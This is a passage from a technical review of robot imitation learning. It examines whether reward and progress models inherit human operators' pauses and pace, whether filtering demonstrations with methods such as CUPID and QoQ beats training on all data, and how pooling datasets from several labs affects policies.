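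Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 policies in simulation. Most of their demonstrations came from trained programs. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a five-fingered hand, they also had recordings of a human operator. The best design depended on who had given the demonstrations:

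| Design choice | Programs' demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ |
| Showing actions to the discriminator | Usually helped | Hurt |
| Limits on overfitting by the discriminator | Helped less | Helped more |

The team suspects that the second reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, suits human data because it penalizes the robot less for differing from the operator. When the discriminator gives a moment a score of $D=0.0001$, meaning it almost certainly came from the robot, the first reward, $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, is about −9.2, while the second is about 0.0001. The first reward therefore imposes a large penalty for anything the operator never did. The robot may have no way to avoid this penalty, because the operator decided when to stop recording, while the robot always had to act for exactly 200 steps. The difference in length may also explain why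 including actions hurt performance, since the robot sometimes had to make the same movement at a different speed.

Human recordings were also easier to overfit. A discriminator can recognise an operator by small habits that have nothing to do with opening the door. Smaller discriminators that learned more slowly did better on the human data. The researchers mention pauses for thought as one difference between people and programs.

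Two tasks are too few to establish which design is best for human data in general, and the team suspects that some of the hammer recordings were failures. But the results are a good reason to be careful with methods, such as T-REX and D-REX, that were tested mainly on programs' demonstrations. Offline reinforcement learning had the same problem on robomimic. A partly trained program makes many errors, but not the ones people make because a controller is awkward to turn.

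## Whether reward and progress models inherit operators' habits

A discriminator rewards the robot for resembling its operators, so it easily learns to reward their pauses. Progress models and value functions are meant to measure progress on the task, but engineers train them on the same recordings, often with labels computed from timestamps. The first of the three disputes is whether the resulting scores measure how close the cup is to the shelf or how the operators moved it there.

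### Labels from the clock

Progress is usually labeled as the share of the recording that has elapsed, so the same situation can get different labels in different recordings. Suppose one operator, moving a cup to a shelf, grasps it 5 seconds into a 10-second recording, so the label at the grasp is 0.5. Another operator reaches the cup after 8 seconds, fumbles until the grasp at 14 seconds, and finishes at 20. The label at this grasp is 0.7, although the cup and the gripper are in the same positions. The label rises by 0.3 during the fumble, as much as it does while the operator carries the cup to the shelf.

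*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much wider spread for T-shirt folding, where the label for a fully flattened shirt can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Operators' habits don't explain all of that, since a badly crumpled shirt takes longer to flatten whoever is folding it.

If two recordings label the same image 0.5 and 0.7 and count equally, a network trained on squared error minimizes its error by predicting 0.6. One person's quirks therefore tend to average out in a large dataset, while habits that most operators share remain. If everyone spends a fifth of the recording hovering above the shelf, the network learns to count hovering as 0.2 of the task, however many recordings it trains on.

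How closely the network can track elapsed time also depends on its input. The images from six seconds of fumbling look much the same, so a network that receives single images should give them similar scores, but one that receives the whole recording so far could count frames. Chen's team guards against this by marking the position of only the first frame in each input sequence.

Engineers often use progress scores to weight behaviour cloning, giving more weight to stretches where the score rises quickly. With elapsed-time labels, the score should rise by 0.1 per second throughout the 10-second recording and by 0.05 per second throughout the 20-second one, during both the fumble and the clean carry. A model that reproduced its labels perfectly could therefore rank whole recordings by speed, but it couldn't separate good moments from bad ones within a recording. Any finer distinction has to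 come from the network's errors in reproducing the labels, such as giving similar scores to images that look alike.

### Time left at the operators' pace

Value functions like RECAP's predict the time left, which is an advantage over predicting the time elapsed. The labels for the two grasps above are 5 and 6 seconds left, and they nearly agree because an earlier fumble doesn't change what remains to be done.

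However, the prediction is still an average over the people in the recordings, so it reflects their pace. Suppose the gripper arrives beside the cup with 6 seconds left in the quick recording and 12 in the slow one. The predicted time left is the average, 9 seconds, and it falls to 5.5 just after the grasp. The quick operator takes 1 second to achieve this 3.5-second reduction, which gives an advantage of +2.5 seconds. The slow operator takes 6 seconds, which gives an advantage of −2.5. The value function penalises the slow operator's fumble because the quick operator grasped the cup faster from the same position.

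It can't do this for a habit that everyone shares. Suppose all the operators pause for two seconds before a one-second placement, and the network can tell how long the arm has been waiting. The expected time left is 3 seconds at the start of the pause and 2 seconds halfway through it. Each second of waiting reduces the expected time left by one second, so waiting has an advantage of zero. A robot that moved straight on would do better, but no recording contains that action, so it can't be given a high label. The pause therefore looks normal, which is a milder problem than can happen with inferred rewards, where a shared error can look like a preference.

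### Marking the stages of a task

SARM replaces the single clock with one for each stage of the task. Annotators watch the recordings and mark where each stage begins and ends. A program then computes $\bar\alpha_k$, the average share of a recording that operators spend on stage $k$, and labels every recording with these shared proportions:

$$y_t=\sum_{j<k}\bar\alpha_j+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

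where $t$ is the time since the recording began, and $s_k$ and $e_k$ are the start and end of stage $k$ in that recording. In the cup example, the grasping stage takes up 50% of one recording and 70% of the other, so $\bar\alpha_1=0.6$ and both grasps get the label 0.6.

The fumble is harder to remove because labels still rise with time within a stage. It takes up the last 6 of the 14 seconds before the slow operator's grasp, so it raises the label by $0.6\times 6/14$, or 0.26, which is hardly better than 0.3. Shorter stages would help, but they take more annotation. The stages' shares also come from the operators' timing, though this seems fairly harmless, since it stretches the scale without changing the order of the stages.

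Chen and colleagues compared SARM with ReWiND, an earlier progress model that uses elapsed-time labels. SARM correctly sorted 35 of 36 real T-shirt rollouts into successes, partial successes and failures, while ReWiND sorted 27 correctly. The gap was smaller on a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack, where SARM got 30 right and ReWiND 28. Both models also train on *rewound* videos, in which the last few frames run backwards, to learn what losing progress looks like. When SARM was trained without these videos, its error on human demonstrations hardly changed, but it sorted only 30 of the T-shirt rollouts correctly. Demonstrations with few failures are therefore a poor test of a reward model that will be used to score robot rollouts.

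The team then used both models to weight 200 hours of folding demonstrations and fine-tuned the same vision-language-action model each time.

| Training data | Success from a flattened shirt | Success from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only recordings under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All recordings, ReWiND weights | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
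| All recordings, SARM weights | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

A better reward model apparently led to a better policy, though each cell had only 12 trials, and SARM differs from ReWiND in its network as well as its labels. The weights also favour fast operators. A stretch gets full weight if progress rises fast enough to finish the whole task in about a minute and a half, and only the fastest 5% of demonstrations were that quick. Speed alone can't explain the result, because the policy trained only on quick recordings never succeeded when the shirt started crumpled.

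### Comparing attempts, and moments within them

Another way to make a reward model depend less on elapsed time is to train it on comparisons. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds a general reward model from over a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. Successful recordings still get elapsed-time labels, although the team checked a few recordings from each source to estimate how long operators had kept recording after finishing the task.

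A program builds the comparisons without human judges. It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, a recording that matches the instruction with one that doesn't, or a normal video with a partly reversed copy, and the model learns to pick the better of the two. Each video is reduced to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality. But the program never pairs a quick success with a slow one at the same task, because both count as complete, so the comparisons contain no evidence that a slow operator's pauses were unnecessary.

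Comparisons and failed recordings do help the model recognise failure. Liang's team measured how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (perfect). The score was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed recordings added as well. The correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful recordings barely changed across the three versions (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94).

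Researchers commonly report the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time as a measure of quality, yet a model can achieve a near-perfect correlation and still be poor at telling good attempts from bad. A high correlation is also a questionable target, because a model that correctly held its score steady during a fumble would get a lower correlation than one that let the score climb.

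In offline reinforcement learning on a mixture of expert and noisy demonstrations, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often, on average, as those trained with the best alternative. The alternatives were a plain success signal and RoboReward, a model that grades progress from 1 to 5. This is good evidence that Robometer is useful on data of mixed quality, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether its scores reflect operators' habits.

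Comparing whole attempts doesn't locate a mistake inside a successful one. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares moments instead. Annotators mark each retry, the point where an operator begins to correct an error, for example by reopening the gripper after missing the cup. The method, ReTVL, assumes that the situation is worst around the retry, so the value should be higher at moments up to 2.4 seconds before or after it. Training uses the same kind of ranking loss as T-REX, but on pairs of moments instead of whole recordings, and a pair counts for less when either moment is far from the retry. Away from retries, the model still learns from elapsed-time labels.

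Marking the retries took about 43 seconds per recording, and the method needed only 30 recordings per task. Three annotators placed the start of a correction within 0.19 seconds of one another on average. They disagreed by 0.51 seconds about when the trouble started and by 0.66 seconds about when it ended, so the team uses only the start of the correction.

The team compared ReTVL with Robometer, TOPReward and the team's own version of RECAP's value function on held-out recordings of four tasks. TOPReward uses a general vision-language model to estimate whether the task is complete. The first column of figures shows the rank correlation between value and time in clean successes. The other columns show the share of retries where the value was higher shortly before or shortly after the retry than at the retry itself.

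| Model | Correlation with time | Higher before the retry | Higher after the retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 32.9% | 91.7% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 8.6% | 82.8% |
| RECAP-style value | 0.985 | 29.6% | 85.4% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74.0% | 96.7% |

A score that rose steadily with time would get 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last one, and Robometer comes close to that. ReTVL's lead is unsurprising because it trained for exactly this pattern. Writing the drop directly into the progress labels, without comparing moments, reached only 48.6% in the middle column.

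Qin's team then weighted cloning on a separate set of mixed demonstrations. Average success over 20 trials of each task was 41% with equal weights, 63% with the RECAP-style values and 80% with ReTVL. But the method covers only brief mistakes that the operator quickly corrects. A slow approach or a pause above the shelf doesn't count as a retry, so its label is still based on elapsed time.

### Scoring movement against successful examples

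*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a robot's progress against a single successful demonstration. It uses a network trained on ordinary videos to judge whether two five-frame clips show similar motion. While the robot practises, the program finds the clip of the demonstration that best matches what the robot has just done. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the match is confident and further along the demonstration than any earlier match, and 0 otherwise. Unfamiliar situations therefore get no reward.

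The robot may move faster or slower than the reference and still match it. But the operator's habits in the reference matter more, because there are no other recordings to average them with. Suppose engineers used the 20-second cup recording as the reference and cut it into one-second clips, six of which showed the fumble. A robot that copied the fumble could earn a reward for each of the six, while one that grasped cleanly would skip them and earn a single reward for the jump. A separate reward for success, which the team adds in simulation, would partly offset this. Choosing one clean recording is also much easier than cleaning hundreds.

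The table shows how many of 30 test attempts succeeded on a real two-armed robot, before practice and after 90 practice attempts with different rewards.

| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand an object over | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

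The confidence check seems important. In one pair of clothes-folding attempts, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the check, but 1.89 times as much without it. But the check also withholds reward from anything unfamiliar, including good alternatives. If the reference path goes to the left of the bottle, a robot that goes right may earn nothing until it rejoins that path. Yang and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks with several distinct strategies.

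Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, do without a progress scale altogether. They train a network on successful recordings, of both robots and people, to predict how the scene will change over the next half second. The scene here is a long list of numbers that another network computes from the camera image. The reward compares the predicted change with the one that actually happens:

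$$r=a\,m-0.3\,(1-m)$$

where $a$ is the cosine of the angle between the two changes (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) and $m$ is the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger. A change that matches the prediction exactly scores 1. A robot that barely moves when it should be moving scores about −0.3.

Dream2Reward's reward depends less on elapsed time than the rewards from two other models. Zhang's team found that the mutual information between reward and elapsed time was 0.011 for Dream2Reward, 0.083 for Robometer and 0.042 for Robo-Dopamine, another progress-based model.

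But a reward that doesn't use elapsed time can still depend on the operators' pace. If the robot makes the right change at twice the predicted size, then $m=0.5$ and the reward is $0.5-0.15=0.35$, the same as for half the predicted size. Doubling the robot's speed won't exactly double the change in the network's numbers, but a robot that worked much faster than its demonstrators would probably lose reward. A robot that moved on where the demonstrators usually paused might also lose reward.

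On 400 real recordings, Dream2Reward separated successes from failures slightly better than Robometer, scoring 0.95 to Robometer's 0.93 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But every failure was a robot's attempt, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, so a model could do well just by recognising human operation. The policy results avoid this problem. In 200 trials across four tasks, a cloned policy succeeded 17% of the time. Steering it with values learned from each model's rewards raised this to 22.5% for Robo-Dopamine, 28% for Robometer and 34.5% for Dream2Reward. The gap between the top two is 13 successes, which could be chance.

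### Values inflated by a rescue

A different error appears when a person steps in during practice. Suppose the robot drifts towards the bottle, the operator takes over, and the cup reaches the shelf. Reinforcement learning passes the reward for success back through the whole attempt, so the drift gets credit for a success that depended on the operator's correction.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, correct for this with a method called PACT. They fit a small progress model to 20 demonstrations per task and look for a fall in predicted progress shortly before the operator took over. At the takeover, they compare the estimated values of the robot's intended action and the operator's action:

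$$A=\max\big(Q(s,a_{\text{robot}})-Q(s,a_{\text{operator}}),\,0\big)$$

If the robot's action has the higher value, the estimate conflicts with the operator's decision to intervene. PACT then lowers the training targets for the faulty stretch by a share of $A$ that rises from about 5% at the start to 100% at the end. If the robot's action has a value of 0.8 and the operator's 0.7, the reduction grows from 0.005 to 0.1. A further loss moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the robot's.

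Average success over five real tasks was 82.5%, up from 58.0% with HIL-SERL, an earlier method that lets operators step in. Operators had to control the robot for 32.3% of steps, down from 47.1%.

Reward and progress models can still inherit operators' habits. The progress model uses elapsed-time labels and assumes that the 20 demonstrations are close to ideal, so a hesitation common to all of them would count as normal progress. PACT also assumes that the operator's action is the better one, but treating every correction as good during training lowered success in Xia and colleagues' chip-insertion test.

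### Whether a rough score is enough

A defender of progress models could reply that this matters little as long as the scores rank actions correctly. On this view, it makes no difference whether the grasp is worth 0.5 or 0.6 if a clean grasp scores higher than a fumble from the same position.

PACT's results support this. Liu and colleagues compared estimated values during the faulty stretches with the returns that followed. HIL-SERL's values were too high on all five tasks, by between 0.019 and 0.114. PACT's were too low on all five, by between 0.042 and 0.152, and on four of them it was further from the observed return than HIL-SERL. It still produced better policies. Lowering the value of the robot's mistakes seems to have mattered more than getting the number right. (The observed returns also include the operator's rescue, so a lower value may be closer to what the robot would have achieved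 alone.)

The RECAP-style values in Qin and colleagues' test also partly support the reply. They missed most of the drops before retries, but weighting with them raised success by 21 points. This may be partly because a value function can still give low weight to failed recordings and unusually slow stretches.

But ordering the stages of a task is much easier than ordering actions, and success at the first doesn't guarantee success at the second. Robometer ordered the frames of clean recordings almost perfectly but missed over 90% of the drops before retries. When Qin's team turned Robometer's scores into training weights, 89.6% of the segments annotators had marked harmful kept a positive weight, compared with 20.6% for ReTVL. The reply is right about scores that are only stretched or squeezed, but elapsed-time labels have a worse fault, because they give a fumble the same credit per second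 as useful work in the same recording.

How much harm a reward model's inherited habits do depends on how the model is used. A policy trained on demonstrations weighted by the model's scores still copies recorded actions, so a poor score can only change how much each action counts. In reinforcement learning, the robot searches for any behavior that scores well. This may be why, on the handover task in Yang and colleagues' study, training with Robometer's reward led to 5 successes out of 30, compared with 14 for a plain success signal.

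Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case in a simulated task of closing a microwave. They trained policies with Robo-Dopamine's reward, and the 20% of saved versions with the highest Robo-Dopamine scores closed the microwave in 0.5% of attempts. With Dream2Reward, the highest-scoring 20% succeeded in every attempt.

### Changing the operator instead of the model

The comparisons above mostly vary the reward model, but a more direct test of inherited habits would fix the model and vary the operator. Quick and slow operators could each bring the cup to the same marked position, and researchers could check whether the model scores the final images equally. For a model that takes several frames, they could also repeat one frame for a few seconds to simulate a pause. If the model measures task progress, its score should stay level during the pause.

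Neither check would reveal a pace that the model had learned from all the operators. To test for that, researchers could use the operator IDs in a dataset such as DROID to train one copy of the reward model on quick operators and another on slow ones. They would then use each copy to train a robot by reinforcement learning. Both robots should start from the same policy, one never trained on the slow group's recordings. If only the robot trained with the slow operators' reward model picked up their pauses, the habit must have come through the reward. If both robots ended up equally quick, elapsed-time labels would be less of a worry than one would expect from the arithmetic.

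## Whether filtering helps more than it costs

The second dispute is easier to test than the first, because engineers can train one policy on all the recordings and another on a selection, then count how often each succeeds. Filtering has two main drawbacks: a smaller dataset covers fewer situations, and some filters need dozens of trial runs before they can rank the recordings. A fair test also needs a third policy, trained on a random selection of the same size. A filter can beat random selection and still produce a worse policy than training on all the recordings would.

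### CUPID on three simulated tasks

Agia and colleagues trained about 500 diffusion policies in simulation to test CUPID, which ranks demonstrations by their estimated effect on the robot's success. They used robomimic's mixed-skill recordings of Lift, Square and Transport, with 300 demonstrations per task. CUPID used 100 rollouts to score the demonstrations. To test filtering, the researchers started with a random two-thirds of the recordings and removed the lowest-ranked. To test selection, they started with a random third and used the ranking to choose which others to add. They tested each new policy in 500 rollouts, spread over its last ten saved versions, and averaged the results over three training runs.

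The experiments compared CUPID with DemInf, Demo-SCORE, random selection, and a method that prefers demonstrations resembling successful rollouts. They also included an "oracle" that ranked demonstrations by robomimic's skill labels, and CUPID-Quality, a variant that also penalises demonstrations with erratic influence scores.

The effect of filtering depended heavily on the task. On Transport, CUPID-Quality beat the published diffusion policy with fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations and a network less than a tenth of the size. On Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate. On Lift, the policy trained on all the data succeeded every time, and about 15% of the data was enough to match it.

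Agia's team suggests that filtering helps most when a task is complex and needs precision. Three tasks are too few to confirm that, but earlier results are consistent with it. Training on mixed instead of expert data had lowered the performance of Chi's diffusion policies far more on Transport than on Square, so a filter had more to recover on Transport.

DemInf kept the demonstrations with the highest skill ratings, yet policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. Deleting the lowest-rated demonstrations first, as the oracle did, lowered success on two of the three tasks, presumably because some clumsy demonstrations covered situations that the neat ones didn't. Demo-SCORE and the similarity method did poorly because successful and failed rollouts passed through much the same situations.

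### When the smoother demonstrations are the wrong ones

The same team ran three tasks on a real robot arm, using 25 rollouts to score the demonstrations and 25 to test each policy. In the first task, the robot tied a simplified knot in a rope. The 160 demonstrations were split equally among four quality tiers, and the poorer ones, which included uneven speed and retries, were also worse for training the robot. CUPID improved success by 38%, averaged over filtering and selection, and CUPID-Quality improved it more.

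In the second task, TuckBox, the robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations showed the robot sliding the bin into place, and 40 showed it first picking the bin up and putting it down in front of the shelf. Sliding took one step and looked smoother. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the camera couldn't detect, and sliding stopped working. The policy trained on all the data slid the bin in every trial and always failed. Policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials, about as often as policies trained on the oracle's selection. For this task, the oracle ranked every pick-up demonstration above every sliding one.

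DemInf and CUPID-Quality both failed this test. They scored the pick-up demonstrations as lower quality because those varied more. Both methods removed recordings of both strategies, which left sliding as the dominant one. Demo-SCORE couldn't run because there were no successful rollouts.

A policy that copied the operators' proportions would have picked the bin up a third of the time, so part of the original failure came from the policy taking the more common route more often than the operators did. CUPID also used information that was not available in the original policy's training, because its 25 scoring rollouts used the altered bin. An engineer who watched those rollouts could have deleted the sliding demonstrations by hand. The result is stronger evidence that the ranking can find the responsible demonstrations automatically than that filtering is better than every other use of 25 failures.

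The third task, Bookshelf, contained a misleading background. The robot had to pull a book out horizontally if it stood alone, or vertically if another book lay on top. The 120 demonstrations were split as follows:

| Scene | Background | Correct motion | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Book with another on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Book with another on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

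The two motions were equally common overall, but three-quarters of the white scenes showed the horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the first policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the book fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials. CUPID removed many of the horizontal pulls from the white scenes, and the success rate rose to 84%. DemInf barely helped because it tended to keep the horizontal pulls, which varied less. None of the 120 recordings was faulty, so a person checking them one by one would have had no reason to delete any.

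Twenty-five trials are enough to detect gains this large. The 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 63% for 11 successes in 25 trials, and about 65% to 94% for 21. A bigger limitation is that the researchers built each dataset around a known fault, so the tests don't show how often ordinary collections contain such faults.

The comparison with Demo-SCORE is also less than ideal. Agia's team wrote its own implementation, and on the real robot it trained the classifier on rollouts from a single saved policy, without the original method's check against other versions of the policy.

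### Passing a selection on to a larger model

Agia's team tested whether a large model has learned from enough robots to ignore a few bad demonstrations. They fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on the rope and bin tasks, using the demonstrations that CUPID had already selected for the small diffusion policies. The instruction for the bin task named only the goal, so it didn't favour either strategy.

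π0 couldn't complete either task reliably when fine-tuned on all the demonstrations, but fine-tuning it on the selected ones raised its success rate substantially. Pretraining had not taught it to disregard unsteady rope-handling or a strategy that no longer worked. This also suggests that a laboratory could save compute by scoring demonstrations with a small policy and training a large one on the selected data.

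The data CUPID selected for the diffusion policy didn't transfer perfectly to π0. π0 did better than the diffusion policy with all the data, but about the same or slightly worse with the selected data.

### Removing outright failures

Lee and colleagues report large gains from QoQ, which ranks demonstrations by how closely their training updates match those of a few good examples. In simulation, they tested it on robomimic's paired Can recordings, which contain 100 successes and 100 failures. When QoQ was guided by ten successful examples, 99.4% of the data it selected came from successes. The policy trained on that data succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the better of two similarity-based filters. These figures are averages over five runs.

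The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language-action model to pick up a banana with a real robot arm, using data from 60 successful and 40 failed attempts. Training on the data QoQ selected gave a success rate of 86.7% over three runs, compared with 56.7% for the better similarity filter. About 84% of the data QoQ kept came from successful attempts, compared with 59% of the unfiltered data.

But DROID and many other datasets already record whether each attempt succeeded, so an engineer could delete the failures without computing any gradients. In both experiments, the team also set the number of demonstrations to keep equal to the number of successes. The results are good evidence that QoQ can recognise failures when nobody has marked them, but they show much less about whether it can improve a collection of successful demonstrations.

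Another experiment comes closer to answering that question. The robot had to pick and place a banana after training on 80 successful demonstrations with other objects: a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum. Training on only the half that QoQ ranked highest gave 93.3% success, much better than training on all 80. One of the similarity filters reached only 20%. However, QoQ used ten successful banana demonstrations to rank the others. The benefit came more from finding relevant demonstrations than from removing poor ones.

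The team also tried using a policy's own attempts in place of human examples. A cabinet-opening policy, trained on 100 successes and 50 failures, succeeded in five of 20 attempts. QoQ scored demonstrations higher if they resembled the five successes and lower if they resembled the 15 failures. Training on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations improved the policy. On 200 recordings from DROID, QoQ separated successes from failures better than the similarity filters did, despite the varied rooms and camera angles. The team did not train policies on that selection.

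### An independent comparison

The developers of the winning method ran most of these tests. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters under the same conditions, using robomimic's six-operator data and policies that received exact object positions. Its main experiments involved 267 training runs and 44,100 test episodes. The table shows the success rates of diffusion policies on Square. "Smoothest" refers to a standard measure of movement smoothness, and "most varied" to a filter that keeps the demonstrations whose paths add most to the collection's diversity.

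| Demonstrations kept | Random | Shortest | Smoothest | CUPID | Most varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| 150 | 70.7% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| 225 | 76.3% | 80.4% | 80.7% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| All 300 | 79.7% | – | – | – | – |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no filter did significantly better than training on the full dataset. A gain is still possible, since the 95% interval for the difference between CUPID with 225 demonstrations and the full dataset runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1. Keeping only 75 demonstrations lowered performance by at least 13 points with every filter the team used. This agrees fairly well with Agia and colleagues' finding that Square needs nearly all its data.

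Filtering looks better as a way to use less data. Training on CUPID's top 150 demonstrations worked about as well as training on 225 random ones. But training on the shortest 150 worked nearly as well, and selecting those only requires sorting by length. CUPID needed 300 rollouts and about 36 hours of computing on a data-centre graphics card, because the team averaged the rankings from three separately trained policies.

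Those three rankings also disagreed, with correlations of only 0.16 to 0.31 between them. The top 75 demonstrations in any two rankings had 27 to 29 in common, compared with about 19 for two random selections. Agia's team had reported that CUPID's rankings settle after 25 to 50 rollouts on Square, but its evidence was that the average skill rating of the selected demonstrations stopped changing, which can happen even if the selection itself keeps changing. QoQ's rankings in the banana experiment with other objects were steadier, with an average correlation equivalent to about 0.66 across three runs, though demonstrations with four different objects are probably easier to rank consistently.

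The comparison has weaknesses. Xu's team wrote its own version of CUPID and tested it only on Square. The team trained three policies on each CUPID selection, but six on each shortest-first selection at the two larger sizes. It also gave every policy the same number of training steps, so training on 75 demonstrations repeated each one about four times as often as training on 300.

The experiments confirm that Sojib and colleagues' power score mostly measures length. On Square, ranking demonstrations by power score and by length gave a correlation of 0.999 and the same top 150. Sojib's team reported better policies after filtering, but didn't train any on a random selection for comparison. In Xu's test, training on the 150 demonstrations with the best power scores gave 76.0%, below the result for all 300.

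Diversity can also be a poor basis for choosing demonstrations. The filter that kept the most varied paths chose 51 demonstrations from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled. Its success rate was 41.7%, while the three random selections that the team tried at that size gave between 59.8% and 62.5%. Skill doesn't fully explain the differences between filters, though, because two versions of another diversity filter kept the same number of demonstrations from each skill group, and their policies succeeded 47.0% and 58.0% of the time.

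### How a test can create a gain

Xu's team first scored each policy by its best result at any point in training, with 50 rollouts per saved version. By that measure, keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations raised success on Square from 76.7% to 86.7%. The team then tested only the final version of the same policies, with 200 rollouts and a new random seed. Success was then 80.5% with all the demonstrations and 79.5% with the shortest 225. For the recurrent policy, a gain of 6.7 points likewise became a loss of 1 point.

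Three things changed at once, so we can't tell which caused the reversal, but 50 rollouts is a small sample. If a policy's true success rate is 80%, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/50}$, or 5.7 points, and taking the best of several such estimates favors those that are high by chance. With 200 rollouts, the standard error is 2.8 points.

Filters are hard to rank across papers because the papers score policies differently. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) reports the best of 20 saved versions of a policy, while Agia's team averaged the last ten, which avoids choosing a version that scored well by luck. The 2026 paper presents FAKTUAL, a diversity filter that needs little compute. In its tests on robomimic, FAKTUAL usually beat random deletion but rarely beat using all the data, and most of the filters that used rollouts or quality estimates did better than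 FAKTUAL.

The most favourable results for heavy filtering still need an independent test. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports that keeping the 50 smoothest of the 300 Transport demonstrations improved success by 16% over the full set, which agrees with CUPID's gains on the same task. Xu's team did not test either method on Transport. It found only that training on a random quarter of the data reduced success from 33.5% to 16.5%, and its policies were still improving when training ended.

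### Keeping the poor laundry recordings

Filtering may fail on a small dataset such as Square's because every remaining demonstration matters. Ai and colleagues compared filtering directly with quality labels on far more data. People rated Physical Intelligence's recordings of operators folding T-shirts and shorts for speed and fold quality. The team then made four training sets, containing the top 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings. It trained two π0.7 models from scratch on each set, one with quality labels in the prompt and one without.

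Without labels, performance could fall as the training set grew. The larger sets contained everything in the smaller ones, so where performance fell, the added recordings did more harm than good. An engineer limited to plain behaviour cloning would have been right to filter.

With labels, performance kept improving as the team added recordings, up to the full dataset, even though the average quality fell. The poorer recordings therefore contained something useful, which the model could learn without copying the poor folding. The labels needed no more human judgement than the filter, since someone had to rate the recordings to pick the top 30%.

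This is the most direct evidence for keeping poor recordings, but it comes from one task and from the company that built the model. A laboratory with 100 demonstrations may not have enough examples at each quality level for the labels to work. The test also didn't include weighting.

The same researchers measured another possible harm from deleting data. They trained one model without the fifth of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The model trained without the varied data did much worse on short tasks that were not in its training data, such as wiping headphones. A filter that removes recordings because they are unusual, not because they are poor, could do similar damage, and a test on the original task might never reveal it.

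### What would settle it

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats filtering, weighting and conditioning as related ways of turning reinforcement learning into imitation. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) calls weighting and filtering the two main strategies for data of uneven quality, and proposes a policy conditioned on estimated action values. The retraining experiments described so far don't compare all three on the same recordings with the same amount of compute.

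Three studies compare filtering, weighting and labeling in pairs, all on folding clothes. In the SARM study, weighting all the recordings beat keeping only the quick ones. In the RECAP study, labels beat weights. In the π0.7 test, labels on all the data beat labels or filtering on part of it. The method that kept more of the data's influence performed better each time. However, the studies used different quality scores, training data and pretrained models, so their results can't reliably rank the methods.

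A better experiment would start with one set of recordings and one quality score for each action. Engineers would use that score to filter at several thresholds, to weight at several strengths, and to label the data, while keeping the policy and its starting point the same. They would also train on all the data without scores, on random selections, and on all the data with shuffled labels. If shuffled labels worked as well as real ones, the gain must come from some other change in training.

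The computing budget should include scoring. If a filter needs 100 rollouts, the other policies should also be trained on those rollouts, or their engineers should get the same amount of time to record new demonstrations. Each method's settings should be chosen on separate trials from those used to compare the methods.

The experiment would also need many more trials than most robot studies run. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% at the usual significance level requires about 900 trials of each policy. At two minutes per trial, that is 30 hours of robot time per policy, and more if training is repeated to check that one run wasn't lucky. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% takes only about 80 trials of each. Small gains are therefore best tested in simulation, but trials on a real robot can still show whether a filter fixes a problem as serious as the sliding bin.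 The experiment should include tasks like both Square and Transport, because the method that does better on one may do worse on the other.

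## What pooling datasets from many laboratories does to a policy

The filtering experiments mostly used recordings from a few operators in one place. In a pooled dataset, the rooms, cameras, robots and tasks change along with the operators. The third dispute is whether pooling averages out each laboratory's habits or teaches the policy to recognise which laboratory it is in and do what people there did.

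Suppose two laboratories record the cup task equally often. Operators stop before the shelf in 60% of recordings at the first laboratory and 10% at the second. A policy that can't tell the laboratories apart minimises its loss at that moment by stopping 35% of the time, which gives a loss of 0.65. If the laboratories have different wall colours, a policy can stop 60% of the time in front of one wall and 10% in front of the other, which lowers the loss to 0.50. Behaviour cloning therefore favours a policy that recognises the laboratory whenever the images make this possible, and the operators' habits average out only if the policy doesn't learn to do so. In a new kitchen, the robot might stop more or less often depending on the wall colour.

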